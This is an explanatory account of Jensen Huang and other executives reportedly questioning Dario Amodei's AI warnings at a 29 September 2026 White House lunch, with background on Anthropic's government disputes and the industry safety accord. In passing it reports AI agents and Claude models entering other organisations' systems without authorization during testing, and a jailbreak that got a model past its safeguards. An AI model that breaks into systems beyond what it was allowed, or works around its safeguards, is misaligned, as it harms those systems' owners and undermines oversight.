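# Jensen Huang's questioning of Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House, 29 September 2026

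## The two men, their companies and the state of the dispute in September 2026

On Tuesday 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump hosted a lunch for technology executives at the White House. In a private conversation there, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, and other executives questioned Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, about his public warnings on artificial intelligence. Amodei replied that it was important to be honest. This account comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) repeated it on the technology site The Next Web, which had not verified it independently. Reports of the exchange appeared from 30 September to 2 October, so it is often given a later date.

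### Huang and Nvidia

Huang co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and has run it ever since. The company designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips it first sold for drawing images in video games. A GPU does thousands of small calculations at once, which suits AI because training and running a model consist mostly of multiplying huge tables of numbers, and that work splits easily into small parts. The main buyers are companies that fill data centers with these chips, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta, and specialised cloud firms that rent computing power to AI developers. Nvidia's sales therefore depend on how much other companies spend on building AI. By the time of the lunch, the largest technology firms were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard noted in *Read the deal* (2026).

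Washington's decisions also affect Nvidia directly, because US export controls limit what it may sell in China, once one of its largest markets. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) described a deal that let Nvidia resume Chinese sales of the H20, a limited version of its AI processors, in return for giving the US government 15% of the revenue. Amodei wants strict controls on such exports, so he and Huang were already lobbying against each other in 2025.

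Huang has easy access to the president. On 14 September 2026, he took a phone call from Trump on stage during a panel discussion, and the audience heard Trump dismiss the dangers of AI as a "hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

### Amodei and Anthropic

Amodei led research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, before he, his sister Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. They reasoned that powerful AI was coming whether or not they built it, and that it was better to have developers who put safety first among the leaders. Anthropic has presented itself ever since as more responsible than the other leading AI companies, as Huamani observed in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are legally required to balance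 shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI".

Anthropic's product is Claude, a family of language models. People use Claude as a chatbot, businesses build it into their own software, and programmers give it coding work. Claude has made Anthropic enormous. Fortune (2026) put the company's value at $965 billion when it filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June. Much of the suspicion about Amodei's motives arises because he was warning the public about a technology he sells while his company was preparing to sell shares.

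### The terms of the dispute

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Only a few companies, known in the industry as frontier labs, can afford to build one. Most of them keep their models on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet. The developer of an *open-weight model* instead publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run or change the model, and the developer cannot withdraw the published parameters.

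An *AI agent* is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools and computer systems. While a chatbot asked about a faulty program will suggest a correction, an agent can open the files, make the change, run the program and try again if it still fails. To do that it needs access to real systems, so a mistake or an unwanted plan can do damage before anyone has looked at it.

*Existential risk* means the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. People who take this risk from AI seriously often favor a *slowdown*, a deliberate reduction in how fast companies develop more capable frontier models. It need not be a complete halt, though opponents often argue as if it were. *Self-regulation* means safety rules that companies set and check themselves, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Politico, cited by Stan, reported that Amodei and OpenAI's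 chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for a slowdown and heavier government regulation, while Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had largely dismissed critics who see AI as an existential risk.

"Superintelligence" usually means AI that far exceeds human ability. Since 29 September 2026, the day of the lunch, "super intelligence" has also been the Trump administration's official name for all artificial intelligence, including systems that are not superintelligent in the usual sense.

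### Anthropic and the Trump administration up to August 2026

Amodei had a long history of trouble with Trump, who hosted the lunch. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) traces it to the 2024 election, when Amodei reportedly called Trump "a feudal warlord" in a since-deleted Facebook post urging friends to vote for Kamala Harris. Anthropic then hired several officials from the outgoing Biden administration, including an architect of the chip export rules that Trump later dismantled.

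The open quarrel of 2025 was over regulation. Amodei criticised a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and the proposal failed. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, argued that state laws would create a "patchwork" of rules and could make the country lose a global AI arms race. In October he accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening the public to get rules that only the leading labs could comply with. Sacks denied that he was targeting the company and said it had chosen to portray itself as the administration's foe.

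Relations were never purely hostile, though. By Kahn's account, Amodei attended an energy event with Trump in Pennsylvania that summer and joined him on a trip to Japan in the fall, and Anthropic supported the White House's AI Action Plan. But the White House left him out of a dinner for technology leaders in September 2025. On 4 December he returned to Washington to meet administration officials and senators of both parties, which Jones described as an attempt to repair the relationship.

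It got worse instead. In February 2026 a contract dispute with the Pentagon became public. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on any use that the Pentagon considered lawful. Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, recount how Trump responded with a social media post ordering federal agencies to stop using Claude, while Hegseth moved to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The government normally keeps that label for companies from adversary countries, such as China's Huawei, and had never before publicly applied it to an American one. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge, Rita Lin, blocked enforcement of Trump's order. (Kahn at one point dates the supply-chain label to April, which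 is too late, since the lawsuit against it came in March.)

A new model brought the two sides back together. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, which it said was better than human experts at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and for that reason limited it to selected customers. Some people in the industry suspected a marketing ploy. Even Sacks thought this warning was "more on the real side", because a model that gets better at writing code also gets better at finding the flaws in it. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, played down how special Mythos was. He expected other companies to have similar systems within months, and Chinese open-weight models to follow a year to a year and a half after that.

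Ten days after the announcement, on Friday 17 April, Amodei met Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, at the White House. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing sources briefed on the meeting, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined them and that both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the discussion. A White House spokesperson said afterwards that the administration looked forward to "continuing this dialogue", according to an AFP report in The News.

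The dialogue did not prevent a second clash in June. On 9 June Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or getting sensitive biological information, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On 12 June the government put both models under export controls and ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, whether abroad or in the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone.

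The reason seems to have been a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration, which found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a law that set out a fair and transparent process, but argued that this order did not meet that standard. This is Anthropic's own account of the evidence against it, though more than 100 independent cybersecurity experts supported it on the technical point, signing an open letter that asked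 the government to lift the controls.

Kahn also relays Politico's reporting that Amodei had turned down a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and that Bessent told him this was "a bad decision". In the same reporting, an unnamed official said that "you can't tell everyone that your product might destroy the world" and then expect the government to stay out of it. So in June officials were already using Amodei's warnings against him, and they took the warnings at face value, or at least claimed to. In September, Huang and the other executives instead objected to him giving such warnings at all.

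The standoff lasted eighteen days. On 26 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would relax the controls on Mythos 5. By 30 June, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable 5's safeguards, the department had lifted the controls on both models. Customers regained access on 1 July, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

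The Pentagon case was still in court. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally and that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. She found no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its own model. Observers expected the government to fight the ruling, and a narrower case about a different Pentagon rule was still pending before the federal appeals court in Washington, as Huamani reported in ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Amodei and Trump were nevertheless on speaking terms by September. They had dinner together on Sunday 27 September, two days before the lunch, according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026).

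### Why Washington was talking about AI safety

CNA's *Trump to host Anthropic's Amodei, Nvidia's Huang, other AI execs* (2026) reports that pressure on the administration had grown after OpenAI and Anthropic said their AI agents had hacked into customers' systems without being told to. Leading AI executives were calling for a slowdown, and 23 states had urged Congress to regulate. Trump responded in mid-September by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was to join him at the lunch, wanted the companies to "self-regulate" and ruled out a moratorium because he feared the country would lose its lead over China.

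## The lunch and the accord: documents and public remarks

The idea for the accord that Trump and leaders of six companies signed on 29 September came from a conversation between Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson. They had sat next to each other the week before at Trump's state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Gold (2026) first reported the pledge's origin in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*.

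### From the state dinner to a draft

Zuckerberg then took the idea to Huang, and the two discussed what principles the executives should put to Trump. Before the lunch, Zuckerberg circulated a draft, and Huang encouraged other guests to back it. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, compiled this account from Gold's article in Semafor and a Politico article published later the same day. Politico's reporters described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect, and two of their sources said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

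All of this comes from unnamed sources. Gold had one source and two others who confirmed the story, and Politico had five, though some may have talked to both outlets. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg's role still seems fairly well established, because the two accounts agree and he was the executive who explained the accord to reporters that day. Huang's role in the wording is less clear, because "helped shape" could mean anything from rewriting passages to commenting on a draft.

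Opponents of a slowdown wrote the safety pledge, which helps explain its contents. Johnson favored self-regulation over a moratorium, and Zuckerberg and Huang were dismissive of talk of existential risk. They then presented the pledge to Amodei, who wanted a slowdown.

### Amodei's dinner with Trump

Altman, Google's Sundar Pichai and other technology executives attended the state dinner, but Amodei did not. He had a scheduling conflict, and Trump later invited him personally to a private dinner at the White House, one source told Axios. On Sunday 27 September, Trump landed at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland and told reporters that he would be eating with Amodei at 10 p.m., according to ABC News' *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate* (2026). CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* confirmed that the dinner took place, as did a Washington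 Post report quoted in Goddard's *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO* (2026) on the site Political Wire.

On Friday 25 September, a federal appeals court rejected Anthropic's challenge to its designation as a supply chain risk, so the Pentagon could continue removing Claude from its systems despite Judge Lin's ruling in August. Amodei also had opponents among Trump's allies, who sent the White House talking points a few days before the dinner about his links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. A senior official told Axios that when Anthropic first discussed a one-on-one meeting months earlier, some people advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

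Axios and the Post both called the dinner the first *one-on-one* meeting between Trump and Amodei. Other reports have wrongly called it their first face-to-face meeting. The two had attended some of the same events in 2025, and both were at a closed-door lunch on 17 June 2026 at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, gave the lunch's theme as the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI.

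The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) relays CNBC's report, based on anonymous sources, that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged the United States at the session to lead a coalition on international AI rules. According to those sources, Amodei wanted the countries to cooperate on access to frontier models, a chip trade that excluded China, and the risks of cyberattacks and bioterrorism. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were then five days old. Trump told reporters afterward that negotiations with Anthropic were "going fine", according to The News International's *Trump hints at positive negotiations with 'Anthropic' CEO at G7 summit* (2026).

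There is no good evidence that Trump and Amodei also spoke privately in Évian, so "first one-on-one meeting" is probably correct. A couple of headlines suggest a private talk. Constantin (2026), in *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*, wrote of a "G7 meeting with CEO", and The News International ran a line above its article about a productive meeting between Trump and Amodei. But that article is about a meeting between world leaders and a group of technology executives.

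### The guests and the seating

Trump held the lunch in the East Room and posted the seating chart on Truth Social. Rugaber and colleagues report that Huang sat at Trump's right and Elon Musk at his left. The official photographs show Zuckerberg on Huang's other side, so the accord's author and its main promoter sat next to each other.

Johnson and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attended for the government. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, while Altman gave the keynote at the company's developer conference. The table lists the executives who were reported or photographed at the lunch and shows which of their companies signed the accord.

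| Executive | Company | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Yes |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI | Yes |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Yes |
| Elon Musk | xAI | Yes |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | Yes |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Yes |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | No |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | No |
| Lisa Su | AMD | No |

The absence of Microsoft and Amazon is hard to explain by the accord's scope, which covers companies that train and deploy frontier models. Their business of renting computing power to others is an unlikely reason, because both also train their own models, and Nvidia signed although it mainly sells chips. They also do not seem to object to voluntary pledges as such, since both joined the one that President Biden's White House announced in July 2023.

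### What Trump and the executives said in public

Trump set the limits of any agreement before the lunch. That morning he unveiled America.gov, a website with an AI chatbot that helps people find government services. He promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and said the government would not support calls for "guardrails". He said America was "leading by a lot" and described the race with China as one with a winner, a loser and no second place. The two countries had agreed during Xi's visit to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump made clear that he did not want to cooperate much further.

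After lunch, Trump led Johnson and the executives onto the White House driveway, where presidents rarely hold press conferences, and took questions for about half an hour while they stood in a row behind him. *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes the scene. Trump called the agreement "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection", and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also claimed there was "a lot of commonality" among the executives, which fits poorly with the private questioning of Amodei that unnamed people later described.

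Trump pulled Zuckerberg forward to explain the details. Zuckerberg said that the companies had agreed on "robust internal controls" and several layers of auditing, and that their boards would review what the auditors found. He also stressed that the public needed to be confident that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. He called the agreement "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to".

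Amodei also called the accord "a start", but he sounded less satisfied. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that he stressed to journalists that it was only a start. Amodei also said that "the technology has very real risks" and that the means of addressing them was "still under discussion". This was mild by his standards, but he said it in front of the president, just after signing a document whose whole purpose was to provide such a means.

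Huang's best-known line of the day was "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." It doesn't contradict Amodei, but it gives a different reason for caring about safety. Huang, like Zuckerberg, was talking about what the public needs to see before it accepts AI, whereas Amodei was talking about dangers that exist whether or not the public trusts the companies. A well-run audit might fully satisfy Huang's concern, but it would satisfy Amodei's only if the auditors could reliably find the dangers and the companies then acted on the findings.

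Public acceptance was urgent for everyone on the driveway. People across the country were opposing new data centers over their electricity use and its effect on bills, and congressional elections were due on 3 November. Trump said the executives had agreed to give local schools more money or take steps to lower energy costs, and predicted that data centers would become "very popular". These promises were separate from the accord's four layers of safety controls.

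On the day OpenAI signed the accord, Altman told CNBC that the company was "pacing" its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model the day before. The accord's terms did not include the kind of voluntary slowdown he described.

### The four layers

Trump posted the accord on Truth Social late that evening. It has one page of text and one page of signatures, so some reporters call it a one-page document and others a two-page one. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers from the controls closest to the model outward, which is easier to follow than the order Reuters used.

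The first layer is a set of internal controls. During training and after release, a company should monitor what its models can do and how closely their behavior matches what the developer intended (their *alignment*), with particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. It should also make sure its models do not hack or enter computer systems in ways nobody intended.

That last item responds to incidents during testing. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. It matters that the controls apply before release because a model can break into someone else's system while its developer is still testing it, and a safety check just before launch would come too late to prevent that.

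The second layer is an internal team that checks the controls. For example, a company might test hacking skills on machines meant to be cut off from the internet. The engineers running the tests would maintain the barrier, and the checking team would find out whether it holds and whether the engineers have repaired any gaps. This should catch plain mistakes, but the checkers work for the same company and may be reluctant to hold up an important release.

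For the third layer, the company brings in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work. The assessment's usefulness depends on who picks the auditor, how much the auditor may see, and whether the findings can be published. The Reuters account says companies "partner with" an auditor, which suggests that each will choose its own. If so, a company could pick a lenient auditor or replace one that found too many problems.

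The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it must ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify. None of the four layers sends these reports to the government or the public. Boards also differ in how independent they can be. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so directors who overruled him would risk losing their seats.

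Large American companies check their accounts in much the same way, with managers' controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and a committee of directors. But the law governs those checks. Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison, and a national oversight board inspects the audit firms. Accountants also have detailed rules for what correct accounts look like, while there is no comparable agreement on how to show that a frontier model is safe.

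The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. Until those standards exist, two competent auditors could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking a rule.

### What the accord leaves out

Stan notes that the accord has no penalties and no timeline, so a signatory that never hires an auditor faces no fine and can always say it is still preparing to hire one. Mascellino adds that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so no government agency gains the power to inspect a company or block a model. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the company is supposed to fix it, but its own directors are responsible for ensuring that it does.

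The accord also lets the companies build their models as fast as before, though they have to watch them more carefully as they do. The unchanged pace suits Nvidia, which sells them the chips. Amodei had wanted both a slowdown and heavier government regulation, and got neither.

He did get a possible opening for regulation. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into laws or regulations, and committed themselves to the measures regardless. Basu thinks this keeps a tougher federal regime possible. Open Magazine goes further and says the White House is already weighing whether to make the framework binding. That seems too strong a reading of a sentence about what might "eventually" make sense, particularly as Trump had spent the same day rejecting restrictions.

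Trump said the accord would be "morally binding". In practice, this means a company that breaks its word will be embarrassed if somebody finds out. This has some force because the companies made the promise publicly, under their leaders' signatures, so journalists, employees and members of Congress can hold them to it. A company that falsely claimed to be complying might also face a case for deceiving its customers or investors. But outsiders need information to shame a company, and under the accord the most useful information goes to the company's own board.

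Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the problem as more or less solved, and wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. A Newsweek commentary objected that morality is a poor way to regulate frontier AI. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Trump suggested that someone outside the companies would oversee the accord. He said he would name that person in the coming days, after consulting the industry, and spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Reuters reported only that he was considering the committee. Trump named nobody for either role that day and did not explain whether the overseer would see the auditors' reports. That access would matter more than who got the job, because an overseer without the reports would know little more than the public.

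### The new official name

Under an executive order that Trump signed the same day, federal agencies must officially call the technology "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". An executive order binds federal agencies, but it cannot change the wording of existing laws or control what companies call their products, so Trump also called on Congress to write the new term into law.

The White House was using the name "Super Intelligence" before the order made it official. When Axios asked about Amodei's dinner two days earlier, a White House official replied that "America will lead the world in Super Intelligence". On 29 September, Trump's guests attended a "Luncheon on Super Intelligence" and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

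The change makes the accord's title easy to misread. The accord deals with frontier models that companies were already training and selling, but readers who know the older meaning of "super intelligence" would expect a treaty-like document about controlling machines far more capable than people. The new usage covers even the chatbot on America.gov, which helps people with tasks such as passport applications.

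This is a problem for Amodei and others who warn about superintelligence in the older sense. They need a word to distinguish systems that might escape human control from the ones people use every day, and the government now uses almost the same word for both. If an official praises "super intelligence" for speeding up passport applications in the same week that a researcher warns that superintelligence could end human control of the future, a listener could easily think they disagree about the same thing.

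## The private exchange: what unnamed sources reported

The Wall Street Journal reported on 30 September that Huang and some of the other executives had been asking Amodei why he talks about AI in such extreme terms, just before they lined up behind Trump on the White House driveway. The reporters, Amrith Ramkumar and Josh Dawsey, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter.

The Journal's articles are for subscribers, so most people know the story from other outlets' retellings, which are also the source of the details below. The fullest is a Chinese-language article from the news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026), published on the morning of 1 October in Beijing (Wednesday evening in Washington). It is a good guide to what the sources described but not to anyone's exact words, because those have been translated from English into Chinese and back.

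### From the East Room to the Roosevelt Room

About two dozen chief executives ate with Trump in the East Room. During the meal, Trump and Johnson got the AI companies to agree to the principles that became the accord. Afterwards a smaller group of executives worked on the final version with White House aides and advisers in the West Wing's Roosevelt Room.

In this smaller group, Huang and other executives asked Amodei why he spoke so extremely in public about what AI models can do and the risks they bring. He replied that it was important to be truthful with the public about the models' abilities and not to play down the risks. The executives then went outside and appeared with Trump. This order fits the building's layout, since the Roosevelt Room is close to the West Wing entrance where Trump took questions, while the East Room is in the main residence.

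The sources are known to have said little else about the exchange. The retellings paraphrase both the questions and the reply, so any direct quotation attributed to Huang from the exchange is suspect. It isn't known how long the conversation lasted or how heated it became.

It is also not known who joined Huang in asking. The other signatories are the obvious candidates, but they did not all share his views. Altman and Musk had both publicly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in mid-September, according to Bao's (鲍) article *特朗普当众致电黄仁勋* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Musk was at the lunch, as was Altman's deputy, Greg Brockman. Either of them could have wanted a slowdown and still thought that Amodei's warnings were overdone.

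The sources did not identify which warnings the executives meant. Phoenix mentions two that had made Amodei a target in Washington and Silicon Valley, that AI models might carry out cyberattacks and that the technology might cause extreme unemployment, but it gives them as background rather than as Huang's complaints. The executives may have objected to those two warnings, to Amodei's talk of existential risk, or to his general tone.

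Amodei's answer did not quite address the executives' question. They asked why he speaks in such extreme terms, which implies that he exaggerates, but no source has described them calling a particular claim false. Amodei answered that the public should hear the truth, which is a good defense only if his warnings are true, or at least well founded. Huang could agree that companies should be honest and still think Amodei's predictions were wrong or far too confident. He had taken roughly that position two weeks earlier about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and said AI might kill everyone within ten years. Bao reports that Huang praised Coxon's courage but said the prediction had no scientific basis. The people in the Roosevelt Room would have had to discuss the evidence to settle that disagreement, and no source has described them doing so.

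### Zuckerberg's answer during the lunch

Amodei had already raised his concerns about AI safety at lunch, where Zuckerberg answered him. Some of the Journal's sources said Zuckerberg told him the best way to address the concerns was for the whole industry to put the principles into practice.

This separate conversation took place earlier, in another room. Zuckerberg recommended a remedy that he had drafted. He did not ask Amodei to explain himself, and he apparently did not dispute that the concerns were real.

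Zuckerberg could speak with some confidence about what the White House would accept. According to Phoenix, he had talked often with Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who oversees an important government office for testing AI. Meta had also worked to repair relations with Trump, whose accounts it suspended after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. During Trump's second term, Meta settled his lawsuit over the suspension, dropped its fact-checking rules, hired executives friendly to him and gave money to projects he supports. Zuckerberg and Huang had also argued against a proposal from researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI that the companies, if necessary, start slowing model development in coordination with the government.

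Zuckerberg's answer doesn't seem to have satisfied Amodei, judging by his guarded remarks to reporters afterwards, but Amodei gave no hint of a quarrel. He said it would be possible to win safely if industry and government worked together, and Trump praised him in front of the press.

### Whether the executives had already agreed the text

Stan, writing for The Next Web on 2 October, places the exchange just after the executives agreed to sign a statement of principles. Phoenix also reports that the companies agreed at the lunch, but places the exchange among people who were still finalising the principles.

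Both versions could be true if the companies agreed in principle over lunch and left the wording to a smaller group. There was time for this, because Zuckerberg's draft existed before the lunch and Trump did not post the signed document until late that evening. It is not known what, if anything, the group changed in the Roosevelt Room.

If the accord's wording was still open when the executives asked their questions, they may have been bargaining, since companies about to promise the public that they can police themselves would not want one of them to keep saying how dangerous the technology is. They were more likely airing a grievance if only the signatures were missing. Little supports the bargaining theory, as no source has connected the questions to any passage in the text, and none of the accord's four layers deals with what executives say in public.

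Ramkumar and Dawsey concluded more broadly that tension between Anthropic and the other companies could hinder the industry's plan to regulate itself. This is plausible because the signatories still have to agree on common safety standards, and an executive who thinks the dangers are remote will probably accept looser tests than one who thinks they are close. But one conversation is weak evidence for this conclusion, and Amodei was among the signatories.

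### How the story changed in the retelling

The retellings agree that Huang and other executives challenged Amodei over his public warnings, which he defended. They differ in the setting and in how hostile they make the executives sound.

| Retelling | Setting | Questioners | Description of the questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 1 October | After the lunch, in the Roosevelt Room | Huang and other industry leaders | "Lobbied" in the headline, "asked" in the text |
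| Maariv, 1 October | "The closed room" | Huang and other executives | "Demanded" an explanation |
| Stan, 2 October | At the lunch | Huang alone in the headline, Huang and other tech leaders in the text | "Questioned" in the article, "pressed" in the summary for search engines and social media |

Phoenix describes the setting as a working session of executives, aides and advisers, and does not say Trump was present. "At the lunch" is probably shorthand for the whole event. Taken literally, it would mean Huang confronted Amodei in front of the president and a couple of dozen chief executives, which would have been a public humiliation. The phrase also makes it easy to confuse Huang's questions with Zuckerberg's answer.

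Most of the added hostility is in the headlines and summaries. "Lobbied", in Phoenix's headline, suggests an organised attempt to change Amodei's behavior, but the text below it describes the executives asking a question. The Israeli newspaper Maariv (מעריב) went furthest, writing in *החיוכים בחוץ, המחלוקת בפנים* ("The smiles outside, the dispute inside") that the executives demanded an explanation and that Amodei did not back down. This suggests they had told him to withdraw something, which no source is known to have said. Maariv credits the article to news agencies, so it may well be based on their summaries of earlier reports.

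Maariv also changed the complaint slightly. It reported that the executives wanted to know why Amodei warns of extreme scenarios, while Phoenix reported that they wanted to know why he speaks so extremely. These are different complaints, because a person can describe an extreme scenario in measured terms and give it a low probability, or be alarmist about something fairly ordinary.

Huang gets the headlines because he is the only questioner anyone has named, and because he runs the company that profits most from the building of AI. The Journal seems to have treated the questioning as a group effort, since its article's web address contains the words "tech CEOs privately questioned Amodei for sounding AI alarm bells" and doesn't mention Huang. He may have led the questioning or asked a single question. The evidence therefore supports saying that Huang questioned Amodei, but not that he led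 an attack on him.

Stan's article correctly puts the lunch on Tuesday, but the date at the top of the page is three days later.

Phoenix's retelling is the fullest, but it has at least one error. Like some other outlets, it wrongly calls Amodei's dinner with Trump their first face-to-face meeting. The mistake could easily have come from translation, and it is a reason not to rely on the precise meaning of any verb in the Chinese text.

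### What the unnamed sources can establish

"People familiar with the matter" could mean people who were in the Roosevelt Room or people who only heard about the exchange from someone who was. It is unknown how many sources there were or how many of them were present.

Phoenix cites its sources in general for Huang's challenge to Amodei, but says that only some of them described Amodei's reply, placed the conversation in the Roosevelt Room, or recounted what Zuckerberg said at lunch. The others did not necessarily disagree, as they may not have heard those parts. Still, the challenge is a little better supported than the rest.

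Several unnamed sources are good evidence that the conversation took place and of what it was about. Inventing it would have been risky, because people from rival companies and the White House were in the room and could have exposed the lie. The sources are much weaker evidence of wording and tone, since one person can remember a frank chat where another remembers an attack. The sources' agreement also counts for less if they all heard the story from the same colleague.

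No other outlet appears to have confirmed the exchange through its own sources. Separate reporting by Gold and by Politico supports the Journal's account of Zuckerberg's part in the accord. This gives the Journal's sources some credibility, but it does not confirm what happened in the Roosevelt Room.

Huang, Nvidia and Anthropic are not known to have publicly confirmed or denied the story. Their silence is slight evidence for it, since companies tend to object when a major newspaper invents a quarrel involving their chief executive. But they also had reason to stay silent if the story was somewhat inaccurate, because both men had just put their names to a show of unity and correcting the details would have kept the argument in the news.

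### Who gained from the story

Nobody outside the Journal knows who talked, and everyone in the room had some reason to.

The story was useful to Huang and other opponents of a slowdown because it showed that Amodei's own peers thought he went too far, which is more damaging than the same criticism from politicians. Nvidia also had money at stake. On Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, Nvidia's shares fell 3.4%. A Goldman Sachs basket of AI stocks lost more than 4% that day, while the S&P 500 without its AI companies rose 0.4%. Bao attributed this to investors' fear that the argument over safety would slow spending on AI infrastructure. News that industry leaders were pushing back might calm them. But the story also undermined the appearance of a united industry that Huang had helped to arrange, so he had a reason to keep quiet as well.

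White House aides were in the room too, and their interests were just as mixed. An official who distrusted Amodei might have wanted people to know that other executives found him extreme, while one who had worked on the accord would have preferred the next day's news to be about the accord.

Amodei's side could gain from the story because in it he defends his warnings in private to powerful people who disliked them. Critics suspect him of frightening people to promote his company, and on 5 October Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, reported that Senator Bernie Moreno had accused him of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. It would have been devastating if Amodei had told the other executives that the warnings were good for business. His reported reply is some evidence that he means what he says, but not much, because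 rivals and presidential aides were listening and he had to assume that his answer might get out.

Both men take positions in the account that they had already defended in public, so it's hard to guess the leaker from the content. This makes the account believable, but a source with a hazy memory could also have filled the gaps with what Huang and Amodei usually say.

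## Amodei's warnings in his own words

Amodei had already given his reported Roosevelt Room answer in public at least three times. In May 2025 he said that AI's producers have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). In January 2026 he wrote that the people closest to the technology should start by telling the truth about it. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he rejected the idea, popular in the industry, that AI only needs "better marketing", and argued that people worry about AI because they correctly see that its risks are real.

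Most of the warnings Amodei was defending are in three essays from 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* came out on Monday 26 January, as Kahn (2026) reported the next day in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. *Policy on the AI Exponential* followed in June. *We Must Pace the Frontier* is dated only "September 2026", but it appeared on Saturday 12 September, seventeen days before the lunch. Day (2026) covered it that day in *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*, and Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, also gives Saturday. Its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dates from November, after the lunch.

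### The forecast behind the warnings

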